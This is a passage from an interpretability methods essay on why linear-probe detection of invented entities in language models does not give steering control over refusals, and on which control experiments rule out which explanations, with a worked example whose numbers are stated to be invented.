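In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) looked for such a gap in Gemma 2-2B. When they asked about invented entities, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated invented from real entities perfectly from layer 5 onward.

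The detection direction was the output vectors of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus those of confident ones. The refusal direction was built in the same way from words such as "cannot" and "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The difference in mean activations between invented and real entities had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, and steering along that difference reduced refusals. Amplifying an SAE feature for unknown names up to 50 times had no effect on refusals, and neither did ablating the 500 neurons that best separated invented from real entities.

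The failed interventions are better evidence for the gap than the cosine of 0.12. The two word lists share three words. "I" counts positively in both, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" has opposite signs. If all output vectors were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The overlap may also explain why the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and barely changed with instruction tuning. Galeone and colleagues interpret this consistency as a stable property of how models represent the two tasks.

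Detection and control also partly overlapped. Steering along the word-based detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. Rotating it 15 degrees toward refusal raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. A smaller test with 20 invented entities showed no clear difference between the rotated and original directions, so it's uncertain whether the rotation itself helps.

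Galeone and colleagues also tested whether a low cosine between the detection and steering directions predicts that a behaviour will be hard to steer, and found that it doesn't. Their comparison case was whether the model wraps JSON, a data format, in code markers. A single direction built from output vectors both detected this behaviour and removed the markers every time. But a detector built from mean activations was nearly perpendicular to that direction, as it was for invented entities. Many directions detect a behaviour well, and they are often almost perpendicular to each other, so the cosine depends on which one the researcher picks. The two behaviours did differ in how well the steering direction worked as a detector. The formatting direction separated cases with and without markers almost perfectly, while the refusal direction ranked invented and real entities correctly only about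 70% of the time. It is a reasonable hypothesis that a steering direction's accuracy as a detector predicts how well it steers, but two behaviours are too few to establish this.

Other experiments also show that a direction can carry readable information without giving reliable control over a model's behaviour. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicting instructions, steering along the direction that best separated the cases raised the rate of the targeted response only from 0.132 to 0.156, while steering along an average of several probes raised it to 0.530. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a readable signal in Gemma for whether a gain or loss has been realised, but steering along its direction didn't reliably change the model's risk choices.

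One likely reason is that probes also include components that later layers don't use. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effects on later layers. This improved steering by a median of 17–118%, depending on the model, and lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablating SAE features flipped the model's answer 17.6% of the time when the features were chosen by both their activity and their alignment with a truth probe, nearly three times as often as when they were chosen by alignment alone.

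### Which control answers which doubt

Different controls rule out different explanations of a positive result:

| Doubt | Control |
|---|---|
| Any disturbance this large would have the same effect | Many random directions, matched in size |
| Any direction with this overlap would have the same effect | Directions with the same overlap, but otherwise random |
| The edit changed some other feature that drives the behaviour | Readouts of many other features |
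| The result depends on how the edit measures or writes the feature | Subtraction, projection and dual writing on the same feature |
| The edit adds an effect that the feature never had | Inputs where the feature is absent |

Random controls should include many directions. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues matched directions by their effect on unrelated predictions. Even then, random directions had on average 26.5% of the steering vector's effect, so comparing the steering vector only with an unedited model would overstate the effect specific to that vector.

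A size-matched control can overturn the conclusion that an ablation did damage because of what it removed. When Kousar and Zia shuffled the entries of each block's disturbance, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in the real ablation, with an average difference across blocks of 0.016 percentage points. In another image classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones, so the method can detect a difference when there is one.

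Some researchers instead recompute the steering vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within pairs. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used this and two kinds of random direction as controls for 109 steering settings. Steering changed the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average, while the average for every control was close to zero. For the swapped examples, an average near zero is weak evidence that the vectors have little effect. Random swapping makes a vector and its opposite equally likely, so large effects in both directions would cancel. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, a quarter of the vectors from swapped examples had cosines above 0.5 with the original vector. The spread of effects is therefore more informative than the average, and researchers should report it together with the cosines.

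If a cat edit might work through happiness, the control directions should overlap with the happiness direction, d_2, as much as d_1 does. Each control can be 0.6d_2 + 0.8g, where g is a random unit vector perpendicular to d_2.

Overlap between steering vectors only weakly predicts their off-target effects, so those effects need to be measured directly. Across seven behaviours in four models, Raj found a rank correlation of only 0.29 between the cosine of two steering vectors and the effect of one on the other's behaviour. Direct measurements can only rule out side effects on what they test. Raj chose steering strengths that limited losses on three standard benchmarks to three percentage points, but accuracy on mathematics problems, which weren't among those benchmarks, still fell by 10.2 points on average.

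### A worked example

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model uses the presence of cats in a text to predict exclamation marks. The model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and the cat and happiness directions have a cosine of 0.6. The researcher edits the activations on happy texts with and without cats and records the average changes in three quantities: the score for an exclamation mark, the happiness reading along d_2, and the score for the word "purr", which should depend on cats. Each control uses 100 directions and the same edit length as the subtraction. The numbers are invented.

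| Edit | Exclamation score, with cats | Exclamation score, without cats | Happiness reading, with cats | "Purr" score, with cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the cat contribution | −1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Projecting out the cat direction | −1.5 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| Dual writing | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.9 |
| Random directions | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random directions with the same happiness overlap | −1.1 | – | −1.2 | 0.0 |

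Edits along random directions don't change the exclamation score on average. If their individual effects are also small, general damage doesn't explain the drop in the score, and the edit claim holds. Projection lowers the score by 0.4 on texts without cats, so about 0.4 of its effect on the cat texts probably isn't due to cats. The remaining 1.1 is close to the 1.2 drop from subtraction, which has no effect on texts without cats. By both estimates, cats added a little over 1 to the score in the unedited runs, which supports the contribution claim.

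The other columns show how cats had this effect. Dual writing holds the happiness reading fixed and changes the exclamation score by only −0.1. It also lowers the "purr" score by 3.9, so the edit does reach the cat feature. If the confidence interval for the −0.1 change is narrow, any route from cats to exclamation marks that bypasses the happiness reading must be weak. The directions matched for happiness overlap reproduce nearly the whole drop in the exclamation score without affecting "purr", so lowering the happiness reading is enough to cause that drop.

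The overlap could still be helpful, as with "December" and "Christmas", if people who write about cats tend to use exclamation marks. It would then be reasonable to say that the model uses the cat feature to predict exclamation marks. The researcher can check by subtracting the cat feature's contribution on real cat texts and measuring how well the model predicts their punctuation. If the average prediction error falls from 0.52 to 0.47 nats, the overlap was making the predictions worse. The best conclusion is then that the cat feature influenced the exclamation marks through interference with the happiness feature, and the claim that the model uses it to predict them is unsupported.
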